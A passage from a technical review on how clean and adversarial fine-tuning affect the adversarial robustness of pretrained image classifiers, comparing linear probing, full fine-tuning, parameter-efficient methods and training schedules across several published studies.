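Retraining only the last layer can also reduce robustness. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that a new linear classifier trained on robust features can gain noticeable clean accuracy but lose even more robustness. The robustness of the features depended on how the classifier combined them. As in the linear example, some of the features available to the classifier can be predictive but fragile, even when the backbone is frozen. Shafahi and colleagues' result for the final layer therefore does not hold in general.

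### Full fine-tuning on a new task

Nern and colleagues compared linear probing, full fine-tuning, and a two-stage method that trains the head first and then all the weights. They trained only on clean images and tested the models with 20-step PGD. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Backbone and ℓ∞ budget | New task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then full fine-tuning |
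|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% | 95% / 36% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
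| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

With the CIFAR-100 backbone, full fine-tuning improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 23.3 points but removed more than 90% of the robust accuracy. The loss was almost as large on Intel Image. On Fashion-MNIST, the fully fine-tuned model kept about 70% of the robust accuracy that linear probing gave.

The results for the ImageNet backbone appear to contradict this, since full fine-tuning matched or beat linear probing on all three tasks, but the attacker in those tests had only an eighth of the budget. Nern and colleagues reduced the budget because enlarging small images creates blocks of identical pixels. The 38.4% on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot be compared with the 3.9% for the other backbone, and might be close to zero at 8/255.

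Linear probing was also a weak baseline here because the frozen ImageNet backbone was so sensitive to enlarged images that it had little robustness to begin with. Full fine-tuning let the backbone adapt to these images, and the adversarial sensitivity score on Fashion-MNIST fell from 53.2 to 9.0. A more suitable image size might have restored the advantage of linear probing. With CIFAR-10 images enlarged to only 128 pixels a side, the frozen backbone was more robust than either form of full fine-tuning at the larger size, though its clean accuracy was lower.

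Intel Image contains ordinary photographs, which suit an ImageNet backbone, and all three methods gave about the same robust accuracy. But an attack raised the average cross-entropy loss more after full fine-tuning (by 0.32) than with the frozen backbone (by 0.14). The attack budget was too small for this difference to change many predictions.

Across the six transfers, full fine-tuning increased the sensitivity score in the four cases where it started below 3 and reduced it in the two where it started above 15. This may be because clean training pulls a backbone towards whatever sensitivity is normal for the new task, whether or not it starts out robust. Testing this would require fine-tuning an ordinary ImageNet backbone in the same way. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the 38.4% or 63.5% came from robust pretraining, since models with ordinary pretraining can also resist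 some attacks at 1/255.

Probing first made the CIFAR-10 result slightly worse, even though the two-stage model's features moved less under attack than those of the fully fine-tuned model, with a score of 6.44 against 8.93. But the two-stage model's head had kept the large weights from the probing stage, and the longest row of its weight matrix had length 4.42, compared with 1.31 for the fully fine-tuned model. Multiplying the score by this length, as in the bound on the loss, gives 4.3 for linear probing, 11.7 for full fine-tuning and 28.5 for the two-stage method. The measured rises in loss under attack, 0.73, 8.7 and 14.1, follow the same order. This pattern does not hold for every task, since on Intel Image the product was higher for the two-stage model but the loss rose less.

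### Robustness during fine-tuning

Li and colleagues measured robustness repeatedly during fine-tuning to find when the damage occurs, which results for finished models do not show. Their backbone, ViT-Base, had only ordinary pretraining on the ImageNet-21k image set, so the results do not show how quickly clean fine-tuning weakens a robust backbone.

The study covers 231 models. For the adversarial tests, Li and colleagues applied seven fine-tuning methods to five datasets and attacked the models with 15-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. They ran the attack every 50 training steps for the first 700 steps and less often after that.

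On Caltech256, a dataset of 256 object classes, models trained with BitFit, LoRA, adapters or full fine-tuning all reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Their robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training, even though clean accuracy was still improving or holding steady. The early rise is unsurprising, because a model with a random head classifies almost nothing correctly, with or without an attack.

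Li and colleagues believe that the models first learn to use their pretrained features for the new task and then increasingly rely on fragile features of the new data. This fits the linear example, although the accuracy curves don't show which features the models use. Robust accuracy fell sharply on Caltech256 and on datasets of bird species and dog breeds while the models gained their last ten points or so of clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it stayed fairly stable over the last two points of clean accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that distinguishing similar birds or dogs requires finer details, which an attacker can change more easily.

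These curves suggest that stopping early could preserve some robustness, with some loss of clean accuracy. To compare the methods on this trade-off, Li and colleagues took the saved versions of each model, kept those that no other version beat on both clean and robust accuracy, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means that better trade-offs are available.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Birds | Dogs |
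|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit (trains only added constants) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Adapters (small inserted modules) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| LoRA (low-rank corrections) | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Compacter (more compact adapters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ (rescales activations) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
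| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit is best for simple tasks and that methods that change the layers around the attention mechanism are better for complex ones. The second conclusion is less clear from the table. Compacter had the largest area on the three harder datasets, but BitFit was within 0.01 of it each time. LoRA and ordinary adapters, which also act around the attention layers, did worse than full fine-tuning on Caltech256, so updating few weights does not guarantee a better compromise.

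A high peak in the middle of training also increases the area. Li and colleagues note that BitFit tends to reach higher peaks but loses its robustness faster. A developer who trains until clean accuracy stops improving would get little benefit from that peak.

Linear probing had some of the smallest areas in this study, but it preserved the most robustness with Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-100 backbone. Pretraining explains the difference, because freezing a backbone preserves the robustness it already has, and an ordinary backbone has little.

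Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for expecting more damage when more weights change. Their model, based on earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, has d weak features with independent noise of variance 1 and a mean of η in the direction of the correct class. The pretrained classifier gives each one a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. They calculate that 99% accuracy then requires

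η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d)

This formula implies that full fine-tuning (k = d) can reach the target using weaker and therefore more fragile features, because its derivation wrongly treats the added weights as applying to new features with independent noise. They apply to features the classifier already uses, so full fine-tuning in this model doubles every weight and leaves every prediction the same. The requirement remains 2.33/√d, so the model gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be worse. The measurements are better evidence than this theory, and they show no simple relation between the number of trained weights and robustness.

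### Feature distortion

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) describe a different way fine-tuning can do harm. They study accuracy on natural images that differ from the training data, not accuracy under adversarial attack. They argue that full fine-tuning can change good pretrained features for images similar to the training data while leaving the features for other images unchanged, so a single head has to work with both.

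A two-layer linear model f(x) = v · Bx, where B is the backbone and v the head, shows how this happens. With a squared loss, one training step on an input x with target y changes B by a multiple of

(v · Bx − y) v xᵀ

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input x (xᵀu = 0), fine-tuning does not change Bu, the backbone's output for u. Meanwhile, the head and the rest of the backbone adjust to each other. When an input has a large component along u, the fine-tuned head receives features largely determined by the backbone's original weights, so its prediction may be poor.

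The size of each change depends on the error, v · Bx − y, which is large at first because the new head is random. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the head first and then the whole network, which is the two-stage method that Nern and colleagues tested. By the second stage the errors are small, so the backbone needs to change less.

The theory applies only partly to adversarial robustness. In the linear model, a perturbation at right angles to the training inputs moves the features just as far after fine-tuning as before, although the new head may respond more strongly to that movement. The backbone in this model can become more sensitive only in directions that the training images cover, including those of the weak but predictive features in the earlier example. Distortion and the reward for using fragile features are therefore separate problems, though a random head could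 worsen both by causing large early updates.

In Nern and colleagues' experiments, the two-stage method had higher robust accuracy than full fine-tuning in four of the six transfers and lower in the other two. Its sensitivity score was lower in five of the six, as Kumar and colleagues' theory would predict. However, the second stage lasted half as many epochs as ordinary full fine-tuning, so some of the benefit may have come from less training rather than from the better starting point.

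Linear probing is not always safer, even for natural changes in the data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one type of image, such as photographs, sketches or clip art, and tested them on the others. Full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on unfamiliar types, at about 73%, and linear probing had the lowest, at about 61%. Accuracy on unfamiliar types levelled off during training, whereas robust accuracy peaked early and then went through a long decline. A method that handles new types of image well may therefore still be vulnerable to attack.

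### Common corruptions and the learning rate

"Robustness" can also mean resistance to common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) studied whether this kind of robustness carries over when ImageNet backbones are adapted to other tasks. They measured the percentage of performance that each model lost on corrupted images, averaged over 15 types of corruption. They found a similar difference between frozen and fully trained backbones, although their results are not evidence about adversarial attacks.

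For object detection with a frozen ResNet-50, noise reduced performance by 36.09% with ordinary pretraining, but by only 21.90% and 16.39% with two kinds of pretraining designed to resist corruptions. With full fine-tuning, these two backbones still had an advantage over the ordinary one in detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel), but not on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the least performance.

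A Swin Transformer, a vision transformer designed for tasks such as detection, had no special training against corruptions, but after full fine-tuning it lost less performance than either specially trained ResNet in both detection and segmentation. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. This is consistent with how fine-tuning works, since it changes only the weights, but it remains a hypothesis because they compared only two families of network.

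Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned the adversarially trained ResNets of Salman and colleagues, with ℓ2 budgets from 0.1 to 5, for detection and segmentation. The model with the smallest budget was the most resistant to corruptions on ImageNet but lost the largest share of its performance on the new tasks. Models with larger budgets lost a smaller share, though they started from lower performance on clean images. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help robustness to transfer. The results do not support so strong a conclusion, even for corruptions, because larger budgets reduced the relative loss. They do show that the ranking of models on corrupted ImageNet images can reverse after fine-tuning.

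A further experiment varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With the same amount of compute, lower rates led to a smaller percentage drop in performance from clean to corrupted images. This is consistent with robustness disappearing as the weights move away from their pretrained values. But lower rates also reduced clean performance and, in object detection, absolute performance on corrupted images. A smaller percentage drop may therefore mean only that the model has learned less of its new task. Adversarial tests that report only the gap between clean and robust accuracy have the same problem.

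### Fine-tuning after pruning

Developers often shrink a network by removing weights or whole neurons (pruning), then fine-tune what remains to recover accuracy. Networks that are easy to shrink may already be fragile. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, study networks in which a few neurons or a few directions dominate each layer. The rest can be removed with little loss of accuracy, but an attacker can exploit the dominant neurons or directions.

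Singular values describe how strongly a layer's weight matrix W stretches its input in different directions, and the largest of them, σ₁, is the greatest possible stretch. Suppose that a matrix has h singular values and that the k largest account for a share 1 − r of their sum. Suppose also that the smallest of these k is (1 − s)σ₁. Then

σ₁ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − s) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

where ‖W‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. The proof needs only two facts. Each of the k largest values is at least (1 − s)σ₁, so their sum is at least k(1 − s)σ₁. And the sum of all h values is at most √h times the Frobenius norm.

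For example, suppose a layer has 100 singular values and a Frobenius norm of 10. If the values are all equal, each is 1, and the layer does not stretch any change to its input. If one value is 10 and all the others are zero, the layer magnifies a change along the corresponding input direction tenfold. The bound is exact in the first case but allows a stretch of 100 in the second, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

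Barsbey and colleagues find that this weakness persists through adversarial training and transfer learning, regardless of what made the network compressible. Nothing in the clean loss spreads the stretch over more directions. Fine-tuning can therefore restore a pruned model's clean accuracy without restoring its robustness, so developers need to test the final model under attack even if it matches the original on ordinary images.

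### When retraining makes little difference

*Evaluating the transferability of adversarial robustness to target domains* (2025) concludes that retraining on new data had only a minor effect on robustness, which seems to contradict the evidence that clean fine-tuning erodes it. The study compares 11 procedures for training on the original data and three ways of retraining on the new data. The 11 procedures include ordinary, adversarial and contrastive training (which teaches a network to give related images similar features), and training with a limit on the Lipschitz constant.

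The most likely explanation is that the backbone stayed frozen. The study describes the features as "solely learned on the source domain", which would not be true if retraining had changed the backbone. If the backbone was frozen, the three ways of retraining differed only in how they trained the layers after it, so we would expect a minor effect. The head also mattered much less than the backbone in the speech models of Mousavi and colleagues. On this reading, the study agrees with the results for linear probing and has no bearing on full fine-tuning.

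*Evaluating the transferability of adversarial robustness to target domains* also attacked the features directly and found them more robust than the predictions on both the original and the new data. The study recommends training methods whose robustness does not depend on the training data. A limit on the Lipschitz constant is one candidate because it applies to every input, including images unlike those used in pretraining. But the limit may no longer hold if a developer later trains the backbone's weights without enforcing it.

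## Adversarial training during fine-tuning

Developers can counter the loss of robustness from clean fine-tuning by also training adversarially on the new task. The network can then learn robustness directly from the new images, even if the backbone had none. This makes it harder to tell what pretraining contributed. A robust backbone might pass on its robustness, or it might just be a better starting point for training, as ordinary pretrained backbones are for ordinary tasks.

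### Early work

An early paper on adversarial training during fine-tuning is *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019). Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, list it among the works showing that high robustness on a new task still requires adversarial training during fine-tuning. Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, moved networks from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and studied the effects of adversarial training in both the original and adapted networks.

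*Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extended the approach to self-supervised pretraining, which needs no human labels. After adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the best model pretrained on a single self-supervised task outperformed a strong adversarial training baseline by 3.83 points in robust accuracy and 1.3 points in clean accuracy.

### Robust and ordinary backbones compared

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the choice of backbone matters in adversarial fine-tuning. It compared six methods: full fine-tuning, linear probing, adapters, LoRA, training only the bias terms, and visual prompt tuning, which freezes the network and adds a few learned vectors to the input of every attention layer. The robust backbones came from adversarial pretraining on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Fine-tuning used 7-step PGD at 8/255,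 and the tests used 10-step PGD at the same budget.

The table gives their results for a Swin Transformer, rounded to one decimal place. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary backbone | CIFAR-10, robust backbone | Caltech256, ordinary backbone | Caltech256, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.5% / 51.8% | 93.0% / 59.1% | 62.7% / 34.8% | 77.4% / 49.1% |
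| Adapters | 70.3% / 32.8% | 90.2% / 55.7% | 41.5% / 10.3% | 80.2% / 52.7% |
| LoRA | 80.6% / 47.7% | 90.0% / 56.9% | 0.3% / 0.3% | 77.0% / 50.3% |
| Added constants only | 62.3% / 35.0% | 90.3% / 56.9% | 1.4% / 1.4% | 79.5% / 52.4% |
| Visual prompts | 66.9% / 35.1% | 90.2% / 57.4% | 45.2% / 18.4% | 79.7% / 53.1% |
| Linear probing | 42.1% / 1.6% | 84.2% / 37.3% | 25.9% / 0.6% | 81.8% / 54.5% |

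The robust backbone did better in every comparison, and the gap was generally widest for methods that train few weights. Linear probing cannot change fragile features, so adversarially training the head on an ordinary backbone produced almost no robustness. LoRA's 0.3% accuracy on Caltech256 is no better than guessing among 257 classes, so training failed outright.

Full fine-tuning depended less on robust pretraining. With a plain vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the ordinary backbone reached 50.45% robust accuracy and the robust one 51.62%. The gap was much larger on Caltech256, where they reached 25.91% and 36.68%. One plausible reason is that CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while Hua and colleagues trained on 57 per class for Caltech256.

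More pretraining data did not make up for a lack of robustness before fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues also tested CLIP's vision backbone, which was pretrained on about two billion captioned images without adversarial tuning. After full fine-tuning, its robust accuracy was 45.26% on CIFAR-10 and only 5.29% on Caltech256.

### Inherited and added robustness

Hua and colleagues then divided the final robustness into two parts. They fine-tuned the same robust backbone once on clean images and once on adversarial ones. Robust accuracy after clean fine-tuning counts as inherited, and the difference between the two runs counts as added by adversarial training. These are the results for the Swin model:

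| Method | Caltech256: inherited → final | Share added | CIFAR-10: inherited → final | Share added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.16% → 49.13% | 99.7% | 0.92% → 59.12% | 98.4% |
| Adapters | 3.90% → 52.73% | 92.6% | 4.26% → 55.70% | 92.4% |
| LoRA | 1.49% → 50.25% | 97.0% | 13.51% → 56.88% | 76.2% |
| Added constants only | 0.79% → 52.43% | 98.5% | 7.06% → 56.94% | 87.6% |
| Visual prompts | 11.50% → 53.07% | 78.3% | 14.62% → 57.38% | 74.5% |
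| Linear probing | 47.10% → 54.47% | 13.5% | 21.91% → 37.30% | 41.3% |

On Caltech256, linear probing inherited most of its robustness from the pretrained model, while full fine-tuning gained nearly all of its robustness from adversarial training during fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues conclude that linear probing does so well because it leaves the pretrained model's robust features intact.

The split does not measure how much robust pretraining contributes, because clean fine-tuning destroys robustness that adversarial fine-tuning could have kept or built on. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning inherited almost no robustness by this measure, yet replacing the robust Swin backbone with an ordinary one cut final robust accuracy from 49.13% to 34.77%, a relative loss of 29%.

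For linear probing on Caltech256, removing adversarial training eliminates 13.5% of the final robustness, while removing the robust backbone eliminates 99%. These losses add up to more than 100% because the two ingredients work together, so they can't be used to divide the robustness into a separate share for each.

Measured robustness also depends on the attack. On the dataset of dog breeds, linear probing had 45.45% robust accuracy under PGD but 30.9% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Adapters fell less, from 42.24% to 36.3%, and so outperformed linear probing under AutoAttack. Hua and colleagues attribute linear probing's weakness at 8/255 to pretraining at only 4/255. That may explain its limited robustness, but AutoAttack also caused many errors that PGD did not.

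Linear probing also loses its lead on Caltech256 in other tests. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, it scored 65.7% and adapters scored 66.7%. Zhao and Bagchi repeated the test at 8/255 with a robust Swin model and 10-step PGD, and linear probing scored 53.43% to adapters' 57.78%.

### Training the head first

Hua and colleagues used their findings to design a two-stage method, robust linear initialization (RoLI):

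1. Freeze the robust backbone and train a new linear head on adversarial examples.
2. Keep that head as the starting point and continue adversarial training, either of all the weights or with a parameter-efficient method.

RoLI is an adversarial version of the two-stage training that Kumar and colleagues recommend for natural changes in the data. Both methods are meant to protect the pretrained features from the large early errors of a randomly initialized head. If RoLI's second stage uses LoRA or adapters, the new modules start at zero, so the network at first computes exactly what it did at the end of the first stage.

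RoLI improved clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy under PGD by 2.44 points compared with a random head, averaged over five datasets and four second-stage methods. Full fine-tuning benefited most, gaining 7.73 points in clean accuracy and 6.21 in robust accuracy. The table compares it with linear probing alone, listing clean accuracy first and then robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Adversarial linear probing only | Full fine-tuning, random head | Full fine-tuning, RoLI |
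|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.16% / 37.30% | 93.02% / 59.12% | 94.18% / 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.65% / 25.46% | 74.36% / 35.62% | 76.25% / 37.38% |
| Caltech256 | 81.79% / 54.47% | 77.35% / 49.13% | 83.78% / 55.42% |
| Birds | 69.88% / 24.56% | 70.83% / 31.55% | 74.28% / 32.03% |
| Dogs | 91.55% / 45.45% | 65.85% / 24.79% | 91.55% / 45.57% |

Most of the average gain in robust accuracy comes from Dogs, where RoLI beat full fine-tuning with a random head by 20.78 points. But RoLI was only 0.12 points better than linear probing there, with identical clean accuracy. The second stage therefore added almost nothing, and the gain came from avoiding the damage that full fine-tuning does with a random head. Dogs is also an unusually easy case for a frozen ImageNet backbone, because its images come from ImageNet. Without Dogs, the average robust gain for full fine-tuning is about 2.6 points.

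On Birds, RoLI lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points with adapters, 2.9 with LoRA and 4.2 with added constants. It still had an average advantage of 3.53 points under AutoAttack, though those tests used perturbation limits of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the others.

Developers can check cheaply whether a frozen backbone suits their task. For both clean and adversarial training, Hua and colleagues computed the relative advantage of linear probing (LP) over full fine-tuning (FT):

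relative clean accuracy = [acc(LP) − acc(FT)] / acc(FT), after clean training

relative robust accuracy = [rob(LP) − rob(FT)] / rob(FT), after adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, clean linear probing was 8.4% worse than full fine-tuning, and adversarial linear probing was 37% less robust. On Caltech256, clean linear probing was only 3.3% worse, and adversarial linear probing was 11% more robust. Across 51 models on five datasets, these two gaps between linear probing and full fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.896. The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Hua and colleagues paired each linear probe with several fully fine-tuned models, so the points are not independent.

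### Starting from an ordinary backbone

Most public backbones are not robust, and the results above suggest that adversarial fine-tuning works poorly on them. Ngnawé and colleagues found that part of the problem is how training starts. They fully fine-tuned two ordinary backbones, a Swin model and a plain vision transformer, on five datasets. Compared with clean fine-tuning, adversarial fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% even with a perturbation budget of 1/255. At 4/255 the drop was at least 10%, and some models learned almost nothing.

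The models that failed had started learning late. Accuracy on the new task rises from the first epoch with clean images, but with adversarial training at 4/255 it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech256, epoch 25 on a dataset of car models and after epoch 30 on a dataset of aircraft variants. The longer the delay, the more clean accuracy the models lost (the correlation was above 0.9). An ordinary backbone's features change so much under attack that the head has little stable information to learn from.

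Ngnawé and colleagues therefore let the model learn the task first and introduce the attack gradually. If ε_goal is the final budget, the budget at epoch t is

- ε(t) = 0 for t < T₁
- ε(t) = ε_goal · (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂
- ε(t) = ε_goal for t ≥ T₂

They set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37. With a goal of 8/255, training is clean for the first 12 epochs, the budget reaches 2.56/255 at epoch 20, and it stays at 8/255 from epoch 37 on. They chose these values based on measurements of the Swin model on the aircraft dataset, then tested the schedule with the same values on six ordinary backbones and all five datasets.

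The table gives clean and robust accuracy for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a budget of 4/255. The attack was a 10-step version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Backbone and training budget | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.27% / 61.54% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
| Ordinary, gradual | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.41% / 61.45% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
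| Robust, fixed | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.20% / 67.11% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
| Robust, gradual | 80.2% / 49.7% | 87.92% / 66.89% | 88.4% / 63.9% |

The gradual schedule made training work for the ordinary backbone on Aircraft, where the fixed budget had failed, and greatly improved its results on Cars. On Caltech256, where the fixed budget already worked, the schedule added six points of clean accuracy and left robust accuracy unchanged. At 4/255, the fixed budget still gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of 30 cases across the six ordinary backbones and all datasets. At 8/255, where training with a fixed budget mostly failed, the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in nearly every case.

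The initial clean phase and the gradual increase in the budget both helped. When the budget jumped straight from 0 to its full value, accuracy usually collapsed and did not recover. Increasing the budget steadily from the first epoch, with no clean phase, worked almost as well as the full schedule.

With robust backbones, the schedule improved clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, which fell from 62.0% to 49.7% on Aircraft. The clean phase may have caused this drop, since clean fine-tuning can quickly erode inherited robustness. A developer with a robust backbone therefore has less reason to start fine-tuning on clean images.

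Ngnawé and colleagues also propose measuring expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to ε_goal. By this measure, the schedule improved on the fixed budget in every case for ordinary backbones. Because the average includes accuracy on clean and barely altered images, it can rise while robust accuracy at the full budget falls. It is useful when most inputs are harmless, but it does not show how accurate a model is against an attacker who always uses the whole budget.

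### Enough training and more pretraining data

With careful tuning and more training, ordinary backbones can compete with robust ones even without a gradual schedule. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers 1,440 configurations, combining its 40 backbones and six datasets with two loss functions and three ways of fine-tuning: all weights for 50 epochs, all weights for 5 epochs, or only the head for 50 epochs. All training used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The tests covered clean images, AutoAttack in three norms, and common corruptions.

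The best configuration was a large ConvNeXt with ordinary supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet, followed by 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Its accuracy averaged about 66% across all datasets and tests. The best configuration averaged about 41% with only 5 epochs, and about 43% when only a new head was trained. In both of these settings, the top three configurations had robust backbones. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best configuration with a robust backbone ranked ninth of 80.

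The ranking is weak evidence that robust pretraining stops mattering. Only five of the 40 backbones had robust pretraining, all of it on the smaller ImageNet-1k, while the winner was pretrained on far more data. The scores also include clean accuracy and resistance to corruptions, which a robust backbone does not necessarily improve. Convolutional networks gave the best result on all six datasets, but the largest models compared had about 90 million weights, so this may not hold for larger ones.

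The choice of loss may help explain why ordinary backbones did so much better here than in the experiments of Hua and colleagues. The winning configuration used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with the loss

CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

Here x′ is the adversarial version of x, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and KL measures how far the predictions on x and x′ differ. The first term trains on clean images throughout, so the model always has an easy signal for learning the task. This could reduce the delay that Ngnawé and colleagues observed, although the study did not test that explanation. The study also used separate learning rates for the backbone and the head, which could limit early damage from a random head, much as RoLI does.

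### Cheaper attacks

Adversarial fine-tuning is slow even when few weights change. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned a Swin model on Caltech256 for 40 epochs on one A100 GPU. Full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours with clean images and 13.50 hours with 7-step PGD. Linear probing took 0.71 hours with clean images and 11.98 hours with PGD. Freezing the backbone saves little time because most of it is spent creating adversarial examples, and every attack step runs through the whole network.

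The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses one large step instead of several small ones:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

The one-step attack shifts every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Using it to train a network from scratch is risky because the network can learn to resist this attack while losing nearly all its robustness to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

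Zhao and Bagchi found no such failure when they fine-tuned robust backbones at 4/255 or 8/255. With full fine-tuning, problems began at 12/255 and became serious at 16/255. Linear probing remained stable even at 32/255, probably because it cannot change the features. Averaged over five datasets, FGSM training took about a quarter as long as PGD training, and the Swin model's robust accuracy was 0.39 points lower at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. Clean accuracy was slightly higher. Under AutoAttack, on two of the datasets, the average gaps between the two methods were at most half a point.

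Using FGSM instead of PGD also saves time in RoLI, which needs two rounds of adversarial training. At 4/255 on Dogs, using FGSM in both rounds gave 64.56% robust accuracy in about three hours, while PGD gave 64.64% in twelve and a half hours.

Zhao and Bagchi attribute the stability to robust initial weights. They did not test ordinary backbones. Their comparison with training from scratch used a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer, so the architecture may also contribute. Developers who start from an ordinary backbone should still test an FGSM-trained model with a stronger attack.

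### Transferred robustness or better accuracy

A model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, so pretraining can raise robust accuracy simply by raising clean accuracy. In *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2024) examined supervised and self-supervised pretraining on 12 downstream tasks with different amounts of data. Contrary to what earlier researchers believed, they attribute the improvement in robustness to higher clean accuracy rather than to a direct transfer of robustness from the original task.

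This explanation is natural for ordinary pretraining, since an ordinary backbone has little robustness to transfer. The dispute is about robust backbones. The split by Hua and colleagues shows that some robustness can carry over, because a linear probe trained only on clean images kept 47.10% robust accuracy on Caltech256, which clean accuracy alone cannot produce. But the split cannot resolve the dispute for full fine-tuning, where almost no robustness survives clean training and yet the backbone still makes a difference after adversarial training.

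A simple factorisation gets closer:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × share of correct answers that withstand the attack

If pretraining helps only through clean accuracy, the second factor should stay about the same when a robust backbone replaces an ordinary one. The results of Hua and colleagues on Caltech256 give these values:

| Model and method | Clean accuracy, ordinary → robust | Share withstanding attack, ordinary → robust |
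|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, full fine-tuning | 52.8% → 71.0% | 49.1% → 51.7% |
| Swin, full fine-tuning | 62.7% → 77.4% | 55.4% → 63.5% |
| Swin, linear probing | 25.9% → 81.8% | 2.3% → 66.6% |

For the fully fine-tuned vision transformer, nearly all the gain came from higher clean accuracy, as Vaishnavi and colleagues would predict. The Swin model gained from both higher clean accuracy and a larger share of answers that withstood the attack. With linear probing, that share rose almost thirtyfold, so the backbone's robustness clearly mattered.

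Training at a fixed budget hindered the ordinary backbones in this table from learning the task. Ngnawé and colleagues largely removed that handicap, so their results are a better test. On Aircraft at 4/255, the ordinary ConvNeXt with the gradual schedule and the robust one with the fixed budget had almost identical clean accuracy (78.4% and 78.3%), but their robust accuracies were 38.0% and 62.0%. The pattern was the same for the Swin models, with clean accuracies of 73.8% and 74.0% and robust accuracies of 32.0% and 56.5%. The different schedules could explain part of these gaps. When both ConvNeXt backbones used the gradual schedule, the robust one led by 1.8 points in clean accuracy and 11.7 in robust accuracy. On Cars, it was half a point behind in clean accuracy but still 6.2 points ahead in robust accuracy.

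Higher clean accuracy therefore cannot explain the whole benefit of a robust backbone, even when fine-tuning changes all the weights. It probably explains part of the benefit, since Salman and colleagues found that robust backbones often improve clean accuracy on new tasks without adversarial fine-tuning.

*Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (2024) also gives theoretical support for transferred robustness. It bounds the loss under attack when the original and new tasks can share one set of features, with a simple linear predictor for each task. The bounds imply that adversarial training on diverse tasks yields features that help protect a new task with little data. This setting matches linear probing on a robust backbone, but not full fine-tuning, which changes the features.

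A cleaner experiment would pretrain the same architecture on the same images twice, once ordinarily and once adversarially, and then fine-tune both models adversarially on the same schedule. Researchers could save checkpoints throughout training, pair those from the two models that have equal clean accuracy, and run AutoAttack only on test images that both models in a pair classify correctly. The test images should be the same because a more accurate model also gets harder images right, and those may be easier to attack. The two models should withstand the attack about equally often if Vaishnavi and colleagues are right about robust pretraining too, whereas the adversarially pretrained model should withstand it more often if the backbone itself contributes robustness.

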